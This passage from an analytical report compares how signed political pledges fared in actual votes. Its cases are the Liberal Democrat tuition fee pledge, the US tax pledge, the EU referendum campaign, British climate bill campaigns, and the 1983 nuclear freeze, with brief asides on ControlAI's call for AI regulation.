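None of the signatories broke a written promise. The March letter included nothing about how anyone would vote, and even Garbarino had warned only against simple repeal, which the bill avoided. They gave way because other things mattered more to them, and there is little sign that they had stopped believing what they signed, since at least half were still asking for better terms in June.

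The bundling made this almost inevitable, because a signatory who voted no to protect solar credits would also have voted to let the 2017 tax cuts expire. Cutting the credits was a tempting way to pay for extending the tax cuts, since analysts expected the credits to cost perhaps three times the original estimate of $369 billion over ten years. Russ Bates, who runs a renewable energy company, said on an industry call reported by Utility Dive that Republican leaders' main objection in meetings was the need to find savings to pay for the tax cuts. A separate vote on the credits might well have gone differently, but leaders controlled the agenda and had no reason to hold one.

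Five of the signatories, Garbarino, Kean, Kim, LaLota and Lawler, cared more about another demand. They represented high-tax states and threatened to oppose the bill unless it let people deduct more of their state and local taxes on their federal returns. They got the limit raised from $10,000 to $40,000. A member can threaten to sink the president's main bill over one subject, perhaps two, and these five chose the tax deduction. Their success suggests that leaders would bargain with a small group if they believed its threat.

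Trump wanted the bill on his desk by 4 July and had already called for a primary challenger to Massie. According to the Washington Examiner's *House hands Trump his July 4 victory*, fewer members voted no than expected, given that both fiscal conservatives and centrists had concerns about the Senate's changes. Trump's pressure may have changed some votes among the 21, though probably not Carter's, since he had already said the credits weren't a red line for him.

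Fitzpatrick's no vote is weak evidence of his views on the credits, because he blamed the Senate's changes to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Still, he was one of the two Republicans who opposed the final bill, and the only one to vote against the carbon tax resolution in both 2018 and 2024. He hadn't signed the letter that reporters used to count likely rebels.

The letter also left out some members whose threats leaders had more reason to take seriously. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told Brugger in March that a fair-sized group from the Midwest had red lines on biofuel tax credits and didn't discuss them in public. Midwestern Republicans had fought for ethanol credits in 2023, when their party tried to cut them in a debt-ceiling bill. The 2025 law extended the main clean-fuel credit through 2029. Biofuels have always had more support in the party than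 solar panels, so the quiet approach may not fully explain the extension.

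## Signed pledges on tuition fees, taxes and a European referendum

The 21 House Republicans who defended energy tax credits never promised in writing how they would vote, but some campaigns ask legislators to do so. Before the British election of 2010, students asked candidates to sign a pledge to vote against higher tuition fees. Most of the Liberal Democrats who signed and won seats did not vote against the increase. An American pledge against tax increases has lasted forty years with few admitted breaches. When the Commons voted in 2011 on whether to hold a referendum on European Union membership, five in six of the MPs on one campaign's list supported it, most of them against their leaders' instructions.

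### The student pledge

The National Union of Students (NUS) asked candidates to sign a pledge "to vote against any increase in fees in the next parliament" and to press the government for a fairer system. The first promise leaves signatories very little room for exceptions, because "any" covers even an increase they consider well designed.

More than 1,000 candidates signed the pledge on tuition fees. Attwood (2010), in *Fees freeze promise*, counts about 400 Liberal Democrats, 200 Labour candidates and only 13 Conservatives. According to the NUS, all 57 Liberal Democrats who won seats had signed (Channel 4 News, *Tuition fees*). Their manifesto also promised to scrap fees. But no party won a majority, and the Liberal Democrats went into coalition with the Conservatives. That autumn, the government proposed to let universities in England charge up to £9,000 a year, nearly three times the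 existing limit.

Times Higher Education's *Coalition survives Lib Dem backbench rebellion to carry fees vote in Commons* (2010) reports that the Commons approved the increase on 9 December 2010 by 323 votes to 302. BBC News' *Tuition fees* lists 28 Liberal Democrats as supporting the increase, including a whip who was counting the votes and so didn't cast one. Twenty-one of the 57 signatories (37%) kept their pledge and voted against it, and eight abstained or were absent, two of them at a climate summit in Mexico.

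The coalition agreement allowed Liberal Democrats to abstain on tuition fees, but their pledge required them to vote against, so abstaining broke the pledge. The 21 who voted no kept the pledge but broke the agreement. Backbenchers who voted yes are the hardest to excuse, because the agreement did not require them to.

The government did need some Liberal Democrat votes, though. If all 57 of the party's MPs had abstained, the increase would have passed by 296 to 281. But 21 voted no, and if the other 36 had abstained, it would have failed by 296 to 302. Ministers therefore needed at least seven of those 36 to vote yes. If all 57 had kept the pledge, the government would have lost by about 40 votes. Like the House Republicans in 2025, these signatories had the power to decide the outcome and didn't use it.

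Ministerial office explains much of the split. Ministers have to support government policy or resign, and The Mancunion's *So how did they vote* (2010) reports that every Liberal Democrat at the centre of government voted for the increase. A commenter on the party website Lib Dem Voice counted about 10 backbenchers who voted for it and 28 who voted against or abstained. On that rough count, just over half of the backbenchers (21 of 38) kept the pledge by voting against the increase, and no minister did. Selection may explain some of that gap, because leaders tend to appoint people who agree with them, and the new ministers may already have cared less about fees.

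All 57 had signed before they knew whether their party would be in government or who would be a minister. A reader on Lib Dem Voice complained that the party had made the pledge when it saw "no chance of being called on it".

Labour signatories defied their party by signing in April 2010, and 15 of them were current or former ministers. By December Labour was in opposition and voting against the increase, so the signatories could keep the pledge just by following the whip. Their record on this vote looks much better than the Liberal Democrats', but it is very little evidence of whether they were more sincere.

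### Who paid for the broken pledge

Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader and deputy prime minister, apologised publicly in September 2012. Times Higher Education's *Parents call for Lib Dem scalps as students march again* (2012) reports a YouGov poll two months later in which 58% of parents with children aged 18 or under said the MPs who broke the pledge should stand down at the next election. The NUS commissioned the poll, so it isn't a neutral measure of how much voters cared.

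At the 2015 election the Liberal Democrats fell from 57 seats to 8. Fees can't account for all of that, because many of the party's voters disliked the coalition with the Conservatives for other reasons. The results give little sign that voters treated MPs who kept the pledge differently from those who broke it. Of the 28 who had supported the increase, four (14%) were still Liberal Democrat MPs after the election, compared with four of the 21 who had voted against it (19%) and none of the eight who had abstained or been absent. Some in each group had retired and the numbers are small, but a large personal reward for keeping the pledge should still be visible. John Leech, who voted against the increase and represented a Manchester seat with many students, lost even though The Mancunion had predicted that he would escape their anger.

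If voters punish the whole party, an individual MP has less reason to keep a pledge, since colleagues who break it will lose that MP votes anyway. The lesson is harsher for the party, whose leaders had let every candidate sign a pledge but would not insist on it in coalition talks.

### How the American tax pledge works

Americans for Tax Reform, a campaign group led by Grover Norquist, has run the Taxpayer Protection Pledge since 1986. *The “No New Taxes” Pledge* (Gale and Kelly, 2004) sets out its text. Signatories promise to "oppose any and all efforts to increase the marginal income tax rates" (the rates on the last dollar earned) for people or businesses. They also promise to oppose any net cut in deductions and credits unless Congress lowers tax rates enough to offset it dollar for dollar. A signatory could vote to abolish a deduction worth $10 billion only if the bill also cut rates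 enough to save taxpayers $10 billion.

Gale and Kelly point out that the pledge's text doesn't mention payroll taxes or new taxes on energy, consumption or wealth, so a carbon tax wouldn't obviously break it. Americans for Tax Reform's *About the Pledge* describes it more broadly, as a commitment to oppose all tax increases, and most signatories would probably be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

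The tax pledge lasts longer than most others and is harder to ignore. It binds signatories for as long as they hold the office, with no need to renew it at re-election and no exception for emergencies. Americans for Tax Reform asks every member of Congress to sign each year, and every challenger at each election. It also publishes a searchable list of signatories and a separate list of politicians who haven't signed. A rival can use that second list against a Republican who ignores the pledge, whereas an MP who ignores ControlAI's statement attracts no notice.

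The main threat is a challenger in the next primary. Republicans often cite President George H. W. Bush, who promised "no new taxes", agreed to a tax increase in 1990 and lost the 1992 election. Gale and Kelly doubt that the tax increase cost him the presidency, because his approval rating was about 90% in March 1991, months after he signed it, and had fallen to 35% by July 1992. Even if they are right, his defeat can deter Republicans who believe the tax increase caused it.

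As of June 2004, 216 House members and 42 senators had signed the pledge, including 92% of House Republicans and four House Democrats. In July 2026 Americans for Tax Reform listed 194 House members and 44 senators as signatories. Another of its pages, *Mark Teixeira Makes No New Taxes Promise to Texas Voters*, reports that 88% of Republicans in Congress have signed and no Democrats have.

### Tax cuts, spending and the fiscal cliff

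At least 98% of the signatories Gale and Kelly studied had voted for each of the three big tax cuts of 2001 to 2003. This is poor evidence that the pledge works, because it requires signatories to oppose tax increases but doesn't require them to vote for cuts. Their party also wanted the cuts, and most of the members who hadn't signed were Democrats.

A precise pledge can secure the votes it covers without producing the policy its supporters want. Supporters of the tax pledge hoped that holding down taxes would force the government to shrink. Yet 86% of the signatories who voted on a prescription drug benefit for older people in 2003 backed it, although it was the largest new entitlement in decades. Of the 172 House signatories who voted on all six bills that Gale and Kelly compared, 80% supported all six: the drug benefit, three tax cuts and two proposals to make tax cuts permanent. These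 members kept their promise while adding to the deficits that make tax increases more likely.

A harder test came when the Bush-era tax cuts were due to expire at midnight on 31 December 2012, just as large automatic spending cuts took effect, a combination known as the fiscal cliff. President Obama wanted to extend the tax cuts for most people but let rates rise for the rich. Earlier that month Republican leaders in the House had prepared a bill, "Plan B", that would have let rates rise on incomes above $1 million, but it never reached a vote. Americans for Tax Reform had ruled that voting for it wouldn't violate the pledge, because the bill raised no taxes and prevented increases that were otherwise due.

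The deadline then passed, and the top rate rose automatically from 35% to 39.6%. Early on 1 January the Senate voted 89 to 8 to restore the lower rates for everyone except high earners, The Washington Times (2013) reports, and the House agreed that night by 257 to 167. Norquist said that a yes vote wouldn't break the pledge (Los Angeles Times' *‘Fiscal cliff’ plan clears House with GOP divided* (2013)). Americans for Tax Reform argued that taxes had already gone up on every American at midnight, so nobody who voted afterwards had voted for an increase. The bill did cut taxes for someone whose rate had risen from 25% to 28% at midnight, but it left people on the new top rate at 39.6%.

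This is a defensible reading of the text. In 2004, Gale and Kelly thought the pledge implicitly obliged signatories to oppose the expiry of temporary tax cuts, but they also saw that the cuts could expire even if every signatory wanted to extend them, because expiry requires no vote.

Still, Americans for Tax Reform had good reason to be lenient. Condemning everyone who voted yes would have meant campaigning against much of the Republican Party, and would have shown other members how many colleagues had broken the pledge together. The group's claim that signatories keep their word is less reliable than it appears, because the group both enforces the pledge and decides what counts as a breach.

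House Republicans voted 151 to 85 against the fiscal cliff deal, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 659*. Most of them had signed the pledge, so their signatures can't explain much of the split. The political leaning of their states explains more. Brookings' *The Fiscal Cliff Deal* finds that 53% of House Republicans from Democratic-leaning states voted for the deal, compared with less than 16% of those from Republican-leaning states.

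### Whether the pledge changes anyone's vote

Republicans who sign the tax pledge nearly always oppose higher income taxes, but most would presumably do so anyway. Only about one in eight Republicans in Congress hasn't signed, which makes it difficult to compare signatories with the rest. Comparing votes before and after signing is also difficult, because many politicians sign as first-time candidates. Gale and Kelly describe how signatories voted but don't try to separate the pledge's effect from what signatories already believed.

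The American Prospect's *Anti-Tax Pledge Electoral Consequences* (2012) quotes the political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling, who argue that earlier researchers had seen two ways for an interest group to get reliable commitments from politicians. The group can look for politicians who already agree with it, or it can deal with the same politicians repeatedly and punish those who let it down, much as members of Congress seem to withdraw support from colleagues who cosponsor a bill and then vote against it. Tomz and Van Houweling propose that a pledge works in a third way, by getting voters to enforce it.

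Respondents in the survey experiments judged senators identified only as "Senator A" and "Senator B". Senators who advocated higher taxes lost significantly more support if they had signed the pledge. Even respondents who disagreed with the pledge punished a senator for breaking it. Norquist therefore doesn't have to convince voters that taxes are too high, because a voter who favours a tax increase may still reject a senator who promised to oppose one.

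The effect held under conditions that should have weakened it. Tomz and Van Houweling ran the experiments during the 2011 debt crisis, and the tax increases they described came with spending cuts and went towards reducing the deficit. They concluded that signatories would almost never gain votes by breaking the pledge.

That conclusion is probably too strong for real elections. The journalist Ezra Klein objected that the respondents knew nothing about the senators apart from the pledge, while real voters know an incumbent's party and record. He suggested that a popular senator such as Tom Coburn might survive breaking the pledge, but that a little-known primary candidate would find it hard to refuse to sign. Voters also have to notice a breach, and in 2013 the group most likely to tell them about one announced that there hadn't been any.

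The American Prospect also describes a problem for any deal that would require many signatories to break the pledge together. A Republican who wants the deal to pass is safest if it passes without their vote, because a primary challenger then can't use it against them. If enough members reason this way, the deal fails even though most of them want it. The fiscal cliff deal passed because 172 Democrats voted for it, and some of the 151 Republicans who voted no may have been relieved.

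*Asymmetric Accountability* reports two survey experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, on governments' election pledges. Broken pledges often affected opinions of a government more than kept ones did, and keeping a pledge could even lose a government more support among its opponents than it gained among its supporters. If individual legislators face anything similar, they should be wary of signing a pledge they might later want to break. A severe penalty for breaking pledges would therefore change some votes, but it would also discourage doubtful legislators from signing, leaving mostly signatories who would have voted that way anyway. A high rate of kept pledges could result from either effect.

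### The People's Pledge

The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership that began in March 2011, is a clear case of a pledge signed by people who already agreed with its aim. Its text was written for voters, who promised to use their votes to help elect a majority of MPs in favour of a referendum. MPs signed it to show that they were in favour themselves. By early 2012, 87 MPs had signed, and the campaign's website listed 86 by name.

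On 24 October 2011 the Commons voted on a motion calling on the government to hold a referendum. All three main parties instructed their MPs to vote against it. The table compares the 86 names with the division list in TheyWorkForYou's *National Referendum on the United Kingdom's Membership of the European Union* (2011). It counts the two Conservative tellers for the motion as supporters.

| Party | Listed MPs who backed the motion | Other MPs who backed it |
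|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 53 of 58 (91%) | 28 of 248 (11%) |
| Labour | 9 of 18 (50%) | 10 of 240 (4%) |
| Democratic Unionist | 8 of 8 (100%) | None (all were listed) |
| All MPs | 71 of 86 (83%) | 40 of 564 (7%) |

Of the other 15 on the list, eight voted against the motion, six were absent and one abstained. The list doesn't show when anyone joined, and the campaign was still recruiting after the vote, so some MPs may have signed after voting for the motion. That would exaggerate how well a signature predicted the vote.

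Even so, this is an extraordinary result for a British whipped vote. Eaton (2011), in *MPs vote against EU referendum*, calls it the largest Conservative rebellion ever on Europe, with 79 votes, up from the previous record of 41. But the campaign can't claim to have created these rebels, because there was clearly a pool of willing signatories before anyone asked them to sign. Early in 2011, before the campaign existed, 20 Conservatives defied a three-line whip to vote for a referendum on whether to stay in or leave. Bone (2011), in *The parliamentary Conservative Party is moving from Euroscepticism towards supporting withdrawal*, counted another 18 who deliberately abstained, five who were away but supportive and 16 who favoured a referendum but voted with the government. That makes 59, almost exactly the number of Conservatives later on the campaign's list. The two groups won't have been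 identical, and Peter Bone, a supporter himself, may have counted generously.

Many of them also had little to lose. David Davies, who rebelled, had no government job, and a BBC correspondent thought the whips had probably written him off as a Eurosceptic already (BBC News' *EU referendum*). Ministers who privately wanted a referendum couldn't say so, according to Bone, so they were unlikely to appear on a public list. The student pledge, by contrast, was signed by everyone who was about to become a Liberal Democrat minister. The referendum motion was also bound to fail because all three parties opposed it, and it wouldn't have compelled the government to act even if it had passed, so rebels could vote with their conscience without defeating a policy their government depended on.

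Guto Bebb, one of the three listed Conservatives who voted no, said he supported a referendum, but only after Britain had renegotiated its membership. The motion offered voters three choices (stay, leave or renegotiate), so he could fairly say it wasn't the referendum he wanted.

Bone also accuses the Liberal Democrats of breaking a manifesto promise to hold a referendum, since none of their MPs voted for it early in 2011. His quotation omits the manifesto's condition that the referendum would be held the next time a government agreed to a fundamental change in Britain's relationship with the EU. The party could say that this hadn't happened. The student pledge had no such condition, and breaking it hurt the party far more.

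David Cameron promised a referendum in January 2013 and held it in 2016. lgonza credits the People's Pledge with contributing to this. It may have, but the 81 rebels Cameron faced in a parliamentary vote would have put pressure on him even without the signatures.

### Pledges to block and pledges to build

The student pledge was at least as precise as the other two, but most of the Liberal Democrats who signed it broke it once their leaders were in government and needed the votes. Its precision made the breach undeniable but didn't prevent it. The tax pledge has held up better partly because Republican leaders also want low taxes, so signatories seldom have to choose between the pledge and their leaders. The Conservatives on the referendum list did have to choose, and they seem to have defied their leaders out of conviction. Only half of the Labour signatories, who faced the same instruction,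 defied theirs.

ControlAI's statement calls for binding regulation without naming a bill, a vote or a date. A signatory could vote against every AI bill and claim that each was the wrong one. Voters would have no clear breach to punish, and they can't remove the peers who signed. MPs don't face American-style primaries, so the threat behind the tax pledge would be much weaker in Britain even if ControlAI copied the pledge's wording.

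This approach would also be difficult to copy. The student and tax pledges both ask signatories to block something, so they could be written without knowing what a future government would propose. The student pledge, for example, covers any bill that raises fees. A campaign for a new law needs legislators to vote for a text that usually doesn't exist yet, and few sensible people would promise to support an AI bill regardless of what it contained. Bebb found a reason to reject even a motion for a referendum, which is far simpler than a law regulating AI companies. A pledge would suit AI campaigners better once signatories have a law to defend.

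## Two British climate campaigns: one became law, one did not

Two British environmental groups have each written a bill and then asked legislators to support it. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a short climate bill that its staff had drafted, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Zero Hour has campaigned since 2020 for what is now called the Climate and Nature Bill. About 190 MPs supported that bill when it reached the Commons in January 2025, but only seven MPs voted against postponing the debate.

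### The Big Ask

*Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* (Carter and Childs, 2018) gives the fullest account of the first campaign, the Big Ask. Childs helped run the campaign, so the two have some reason to rate it highly, but they also draw on about 20 interviews with people close to climate policy at the time.

Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, two of the group's campaigners, came up with the idea in late 2004. The government had a target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2010. Worthington thought a target for a single year was bad policy, because a country could take "a really wiggly path" to it. Suppose one country cuts its emissions by 2 units a year, from 100 to 80 over ten years, and emits 890 units in total. Another stays at 100 for nine years, drops to 80 in the tenth and emits 980. Both meet the target, but the second warms the planet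 more. Worthington wanted a legal limit on total emissions over each five-year period, which she called a carbon budget.

In public, the campaign made a simpler demand, for a law requiring emissions cuts of at least 3% every year. Friends of the Earth deliberately didn't say how the government should make the cuts. It even avoided rejecting nuclear power, because a row about that could have lost it supporters.

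Three backbenchers, one from each main party, introduced the draft in Parliament in April 2005. The full campaign began in May, with the singer Thom Yorke as its public face and an early day motion for MPs to sign. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, said a new law was unnecessary. The government kept that position for more than a year as more MPs signed the motion.

| Date | MPs who had signed | Government's position |
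|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | More than 200 | Against a new law |
| May 2006 | About 300 | Against a new law |
| 1 September 2006 | 380 | Against a new law |
| November 2006 | 412 | Bill promised in the Queen's Speech |

In the end, 64% of MPs signed the motion, including a majority in every party. Only four early day motions since 1939 had gathered more signatures.

Most of the pressure on MPs came from their constituents. By November 2006 about 130,000 people had asked their MP to support the bill, mostly by postcard, or roughly 200 for each of the 646 MPs. Campaigners had noticed that 200 postcards were usually enough to get an MP to sign, so local groups tried to reach that number everywhere. The postcards may not have caused the signatures, since MPs with many environmentally minded constituents may have been willing to sign anyway. But the difference in volume may help explain why ControlAI's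 emails, which averaged about 15 per MP, produced so few signatures.

### How the government changed its mind

The Conservatives elected David Cameron as their leader in December 2005, and he used the environment to change the party's harsh image. Gordon Brown, the chancellor, hoped to be the next prime minister and couldn't leave the subject to Cameron. Within weeks Brown invited environmental groups to Downing Street and encouraged them to mobilise the public, to make it politically easier for the government to act.

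On 1 September 2006 Cameron joined the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill. The Liberal Democrats backed one the same day. David Miliband, who had replaced Beckett in May, had been unenthusiastic, but now said privately that Labour couldn't be seen as the only party against the idea. Within six weeks he told Parliament that the government would legislate. The prime minister, Tony Blair, was still avoiding a firm commitment on 25 October, when Cameron asked him, "Are we getting a bill: yes or no?" The government promised one in the Queen's Speech on 15 November.

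The government's draft bill, published in March 2007, set a target of cutting emissions 60% by 2050. Friends of the Earth wanted 80%, the inclusion of international aviation and shipping, and a binding target for every year. In June 2008 more than 80 Labour MPs joined calls for a tougher bill. Ministers conceded the first two demands that October, on the advice of the new Committee on Climate Change. They refused annual targets, which Miliband had called "silly" because one cold winter could cause the government to miss them. Worthington, whom he had hired to help write the bill, thought they were a distraction.

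The concession on aviation and shipping was smaller than it looked. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) reports that the first five carbon budgets left room for these emissions without counting them.

On 28 October 2008 the Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3, and it received Royal Assent in November. Carbon Brief gives the result as 465 to 5, probably because it includes the two tellers on each side. It counts 263 Labour MPs, 131 Conservatives and 52 Liberal Democrats in favour. About 176 MPs took no part, so the Commons was less united than the result suggests, but open opposition had almost disappeared.

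### How much the signatures contributed

The final vote can't show whether signing predicted how MPs would vote, because almost all of them voted the same way, with 465 in favour and three against. At least 53 of those in favour had never signed, since there were only 412 signatories. Labour signatories could also vote for the bill without defying their party, because by then it was a government bill.

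More than half of all MPs had signed by 1 September 2006, but the government still opposed a bill. It changed its position within six weeks of Cameron's announcement. Ministers could ignore a majority of signatures because MPs had no way to force a vote. They found it much harder to be less green than the Conservatives. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government told Carbon Brief that Miliband could persuade a sceptical Brown to accept legally binding targets because Cameron was so enthusiastic.

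The signatures still had some value, because a party leader takes less of a risk in adopting a bill that many of his own MPs have already endorsed. Friends of the Earth had also lobbied people close to Cameron, and it had a bill ready when he wanted a green policy. If it had spent those 18 months only raising awareness, he might have chosen something vaguer.

People involved at the time gave the campaign a lot of credit, and Miliband publicly acknowledged its role on the day of the Queen's Speech. Carter and Childs call its influence "profound", but accept that it was one cause among several. Climate science was also getting stronger, Al Gore's film had drawn a wide audience, and the Stern Review of October 2006 had warned of huge economic damage. The campaign seems to have largely determined what kind of law Britain got, while party competition seems to have determined when it got one. Nobody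 knows whether 200 signatures would have been as effective as 412.

### The Climate and Nature Bill

Zero Hour set out to go further than the 2008 Act. Its bill would cover nature as well as climate and count emissions from making goods that Britain imports. It would also set up a citizens' assembly to advise on the strategy, and ministers would have to include any proposal that 66% of the assembly's members supported.

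lgonza reports that 192 MPs and 54 peers supported the bill by spring 2026, along with 75,523 registered members of the public. Caroline Lucas, then the only Green MP, introduced the first version in 2020. Later sponsors included Alex Sobel, who went on to introduce the superintelligence bill. None of these versions had a realistic chance of becoming law. The opportunity came when Roz Savage, a new Liberal Democrat MP, won a place in the ballot for private members' bills and chose this one. Her second reading debate, at which MPs decide whether a bill should continue, was on Friday 24 January 2025.

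To prevent opponents from talking until time ran out, supporters needed at least 100 MPs to vote for a closure motion. They then had to win the vote on the bill itself. Nadia Whittome, a Labour cosponsor, put the number of supporters at around 200, including 90 Labour MPs (Hansard, *Climate and Nature Bill*, 2025). Zero Hour's *So, what's next for the CAN Bill campaign?* gives 191. Either number was about twice what a closure needed, but enough supporters still had to come to Westminster on a Friday and be willing to defy the whips.

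### The deal with the government

The government was unwilling to let its MPs vote freely. According to Zero Hour's *CAN Bill*, Labour supporters of the bill faced the threat of a three-line whip while ministers negotiated with Savage until the last moment. Carla Denyer, a Green cosponsor, told the Commons that ministers had ignored the campaign for months and met Savage only ten days before the debate. She said they insisted from the start that Savage shouldn't push for a vote, and that their offers got worse as the day approached, ending with a meeting with Energy Secretary Ed Miliband, a general promise to work together and a video.

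Savage accepted. She told MPs that as a member of the third-largest party she could change policy only by working with the government. Whittome argued that a vote would mean losing the concessions already won. Denyer called the offer "peanuts" and said she would force a vote if ministers didn't improve it.

The only vote on the bill that day was on the government's proposal to adjourn the debate until 11 July. MPs agreed by 120 votes to 7, according to Further Reading's *Roz Savage reveals the true reasons* (2025), a blog post hostile to the bill. So at most seven of the bill's 191 supporters voted to continue. The totals don't show how many of the others attended, but even if all 127 voters and the four tellers were supporters, 60 of the 191 didn't take part.

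A vote to adjourn was not necessarily reneging. Savage herself had agreed to the deal, and a supporter could reasonably prefer a promise from ministers to near-certain defeat. With some 400 Labour MPs, the government could easily have outvoted 191 people. But because of the deal, the 90 Labour supporters never had to choose between the bill and their party, so nobody knows how many would have kept their word.

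The promise was vaguer than the campaign suggested. Zero Hour reported that Mary Creagh, the nature minister, had promised "binding commitments". According to Hansard, an MP used those words when asking her for commitments on nature, and Creagh replied, "I give the hon. Member my assurances on that." The next steps she listed included a meeting the following week and better reporting of emissions from imports. Miliband went a little further in his video by mentioning legislation.

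The debate never resumed. Westminster Brief's *Climate and Nature Bill* records no activity after 24 January 2025, and the bill lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026. An early day motion about the adjournment, tabled in May 2025, attracted 106 signatures, equivalent to just over half of the bill's supporters, although signing involved little effort or risk (UK Parliament's *Climate and Nature Bill* (2025)). Zero Hour's own list went from 191 MPs the day after the debate to 192 more than a year later, so the bill kept its public support but had stopped gaining new supporters.

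### Why only one of the bills passed

The two campaigns aimed at different kinds of bill. Friends of the Earth had already campaigned for private members' bills on home energy and road traffic, with less success. It concluded that a law on this scale needed the government's time and support, so it wrote its draft to persuade ministers to introduce their own. Zero Hour, by contrast, calls itself "a private member's bill campaign". Savage's place in the ballot gave her bill priority for debate, but that didn't help once the government opposed it. The government also interrupted that Friday's debate at 11 am for a statement on defence procurement, which Zero Hour suspects was meant to use up time.

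No rival party leader put pressure on Labour in 2025 as Cameron had in 2006. Two Conservative backbenchers, Roger Gale and Simon Hoare, spoke in favour of the Climate and Nature Bill, but their party's spokesman opposed it. Labour could lose some votes to the Liberal Democrats and Greens by blocking the bill, but it had no reason to fear that its main opponent would look greener.

The campaigns also differed greatly in how much public pressure they created, though this is harder to measure. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff and shut down many of its other campaigns to concentrate on the Big Ask, which got about 200 people per constituency to write to their MP in 18 months. Zero Hour had about 15 people, mostly volunteers. It registered about 116 supporters per constituency over more than five years, and not all of them will have written to their MP.

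Supporting the bill in 2025 was also much riskier for a Labour MP than signing the motion had been in 2006. The motion went against the government's position, but MPs weren't punished for signing it, and the government then adopted the idea. By January 2025, Labour had suspended MPs for defying a three-line whip over the benefit cap, so a Labour supporter of the climate bill had to take the threat of suspension seriously. Liberal Democrats and Greens did not face that risk in voting for the bill.

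The bills' wording made some of this worse. The Big Ask's demand imposed no immediate cost on anyone and let ministers choose the methods. Zero Hour's bill called for an end to extracting and importing fossil fuels "as rapidly as possible", and the Conservative spokesman asked how supporters would keep the lights on when the wind didn't blow. Even Denyer objected to one clause, a late addition that discouraged large renewable energy projects. Ministers could also say that Britain already had a climate law, so they had less to gain from another.

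All of these conditions differed at once, so two campaigns can't show how much each one mattered. Competition between the parties looks the most important, because it was the condition that changed just before the government gave way in 2006. Wide support was not enough by itself. Groups linked to Friends of the Earth tried the same campaign elsewhere in Europe, and in Hungary a climate bill won the backing of more than 400 civil society groups and a parliamentary committee, but the government dropped it just before the 2010 election under pressure from the fossil fuel industry.

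### The pledge to repeal the Act

The agreement behind the 2008 Act weakened gradually. Barry Gardiner, a Labour MP, said in the January 2025 debate that it had lasted until about 2015 (Parallel Parliament's *Climate and Nature Bill* (2025)). That seems too early, since Conservative governments raised the 2050 target to net zero in 2019 and legislated for another carbon budget in 2021. Rishi Sunak rolled back some climate policies as prime minister in 2023 but kept the Act.

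Kemi Badenoch ended the agreement on 2 October 2025 by promising that a Conservative government would repeal the law. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) says a strategy for cheap energy would replace it. Theresa May, who had introduced the net zero target, called the plan a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded ‘catastrophic mistake’ by May*).

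Few of the MPs who passed the Act were still in the Commons by then. Nobody seems to have published a count, but only about 20 of the 121 Conservatives who won seats in 2024 had been MPs in 2008, judging by when they were first elected. Even if all 20 had voted for the Act, about 85% of its 131 Conservative supporters had left the Commons. Badenoch first became an MP in 2017, so she wasn't reversing a vote of her own.

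Replacement explains only part of the change, because some of the politicians now calling for repeal had previously praised the Act. Claire Coutinho, the shadow energy secretary, had written 18 months earlier, when she was energy secretary, of an "unwavering commitment" to the legislated targets. In November 2025 a Labour MP read out a passage from the website of Andrew Bowie, one of her deputies, expressing pride in Britain's "landmark" Act. Asked whether he now wanted to scrap it, Bowie said yes (Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025)). They changed position along with their party, as had the American Republicans who gave up on emissions limits.

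### Whether the law can outlive the agreement

The Act is still in force. On 24 June 2026 the Commons approved the seventh carbon budget, which covers emissions around 2040, by 329 votes to 93 (TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026); Ayes and Noes' *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?* gives 332 to 94). Holder (2026) reports in *'A decisive moment'* that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens voted for it and the Conservatives and Reform UK voted against. The budget passed easily, although opposition had grown from three votes to more than ninety.

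Government opposition stopped Zero Hour's bill, and opponents of the Act now face the same obstacle with theirs. On 2 September 2026 Bowie was due to propose a repeal bill in a ten-minute speech (UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026)). VoteClimate's *Climate-Related Parliamentary Votes*, a list current in October, includes no vote on it.

The best evidence that the statute has force of its own is two High Court rulings from before the pledge. A list of 412 signatures could not have given the court grounds for either one. In 2022 the court ruled that the Conservative government's plan for meeting its carbon budgets was unlawful because it didn't explain in enough detail how the cuts would happen. In 2024 it also ruled against the replacement plan.

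However, the Act has not yet faced a majority that wants to repeal it, because Labour has governed throughout the 14 months since Badenoch's pledge. Parliament can repeal any statute by a simple majority. In the United States, Republicans cut back the energy tax credits in President Biden's climate law less than three years after they were created. The Act therefore gives only limited support to the claim that a law outlasts the agreement behind it, since it has survived the loss of one main party's support only while that party was out of power.

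The Act also depends on later votes more than most laws do. Every five years Parliament has to approve a new carbon budget, set 12 years ahead, and the Act doesn't specify how strict it must be. The next one is due in about 2031, and an election must take place by August 2029, so a future Parliament will decide on that budget if the Act is still in force.

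## The nuclear freeze resolution and the missile vote of 1983

The MPs who signed the Big Ask's motion waited up to three years to vote on a climate law, and by then the government supported it. The US House of Representatives faced a quicker and harder test in 1983. On 4 May it passed a resolution calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons by 278 votes to 149. Twenty days later it voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten nuclear warheads. At least 82 members voted for both the freeze and the missile money.

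### The proposal and the movement

The freeze began with a 1980 memorandum by Randall Forsberg, who ran a disarmament research institute in Massachusetts. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, she reasoned that the next generation of weapons would be better at destroying the other side's forces, so each government would have more reason to fire first in a crisis.

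Voters in western Massachusetts approved a nuclear freeze in a referendum that November. Within about two years, every state had active campaigns. A poll in April 1982 found 74% of Americans in favour of a freeze that both sides could verify and 18% against. In November 1982, freeze measures passed on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where they appeared. By the campaign's own estimate, the movement also produced a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats.

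Arms control experts disagreed about the proposal. Some endorsed it. Others thought a freeze on everything would take years to negotiate and would distract from SALT II, a treaty the two countries had signed but the Senate hadn't ratified. A third group shared these doubts but supported the freeze anyway, to push President Reagan into negotiating.

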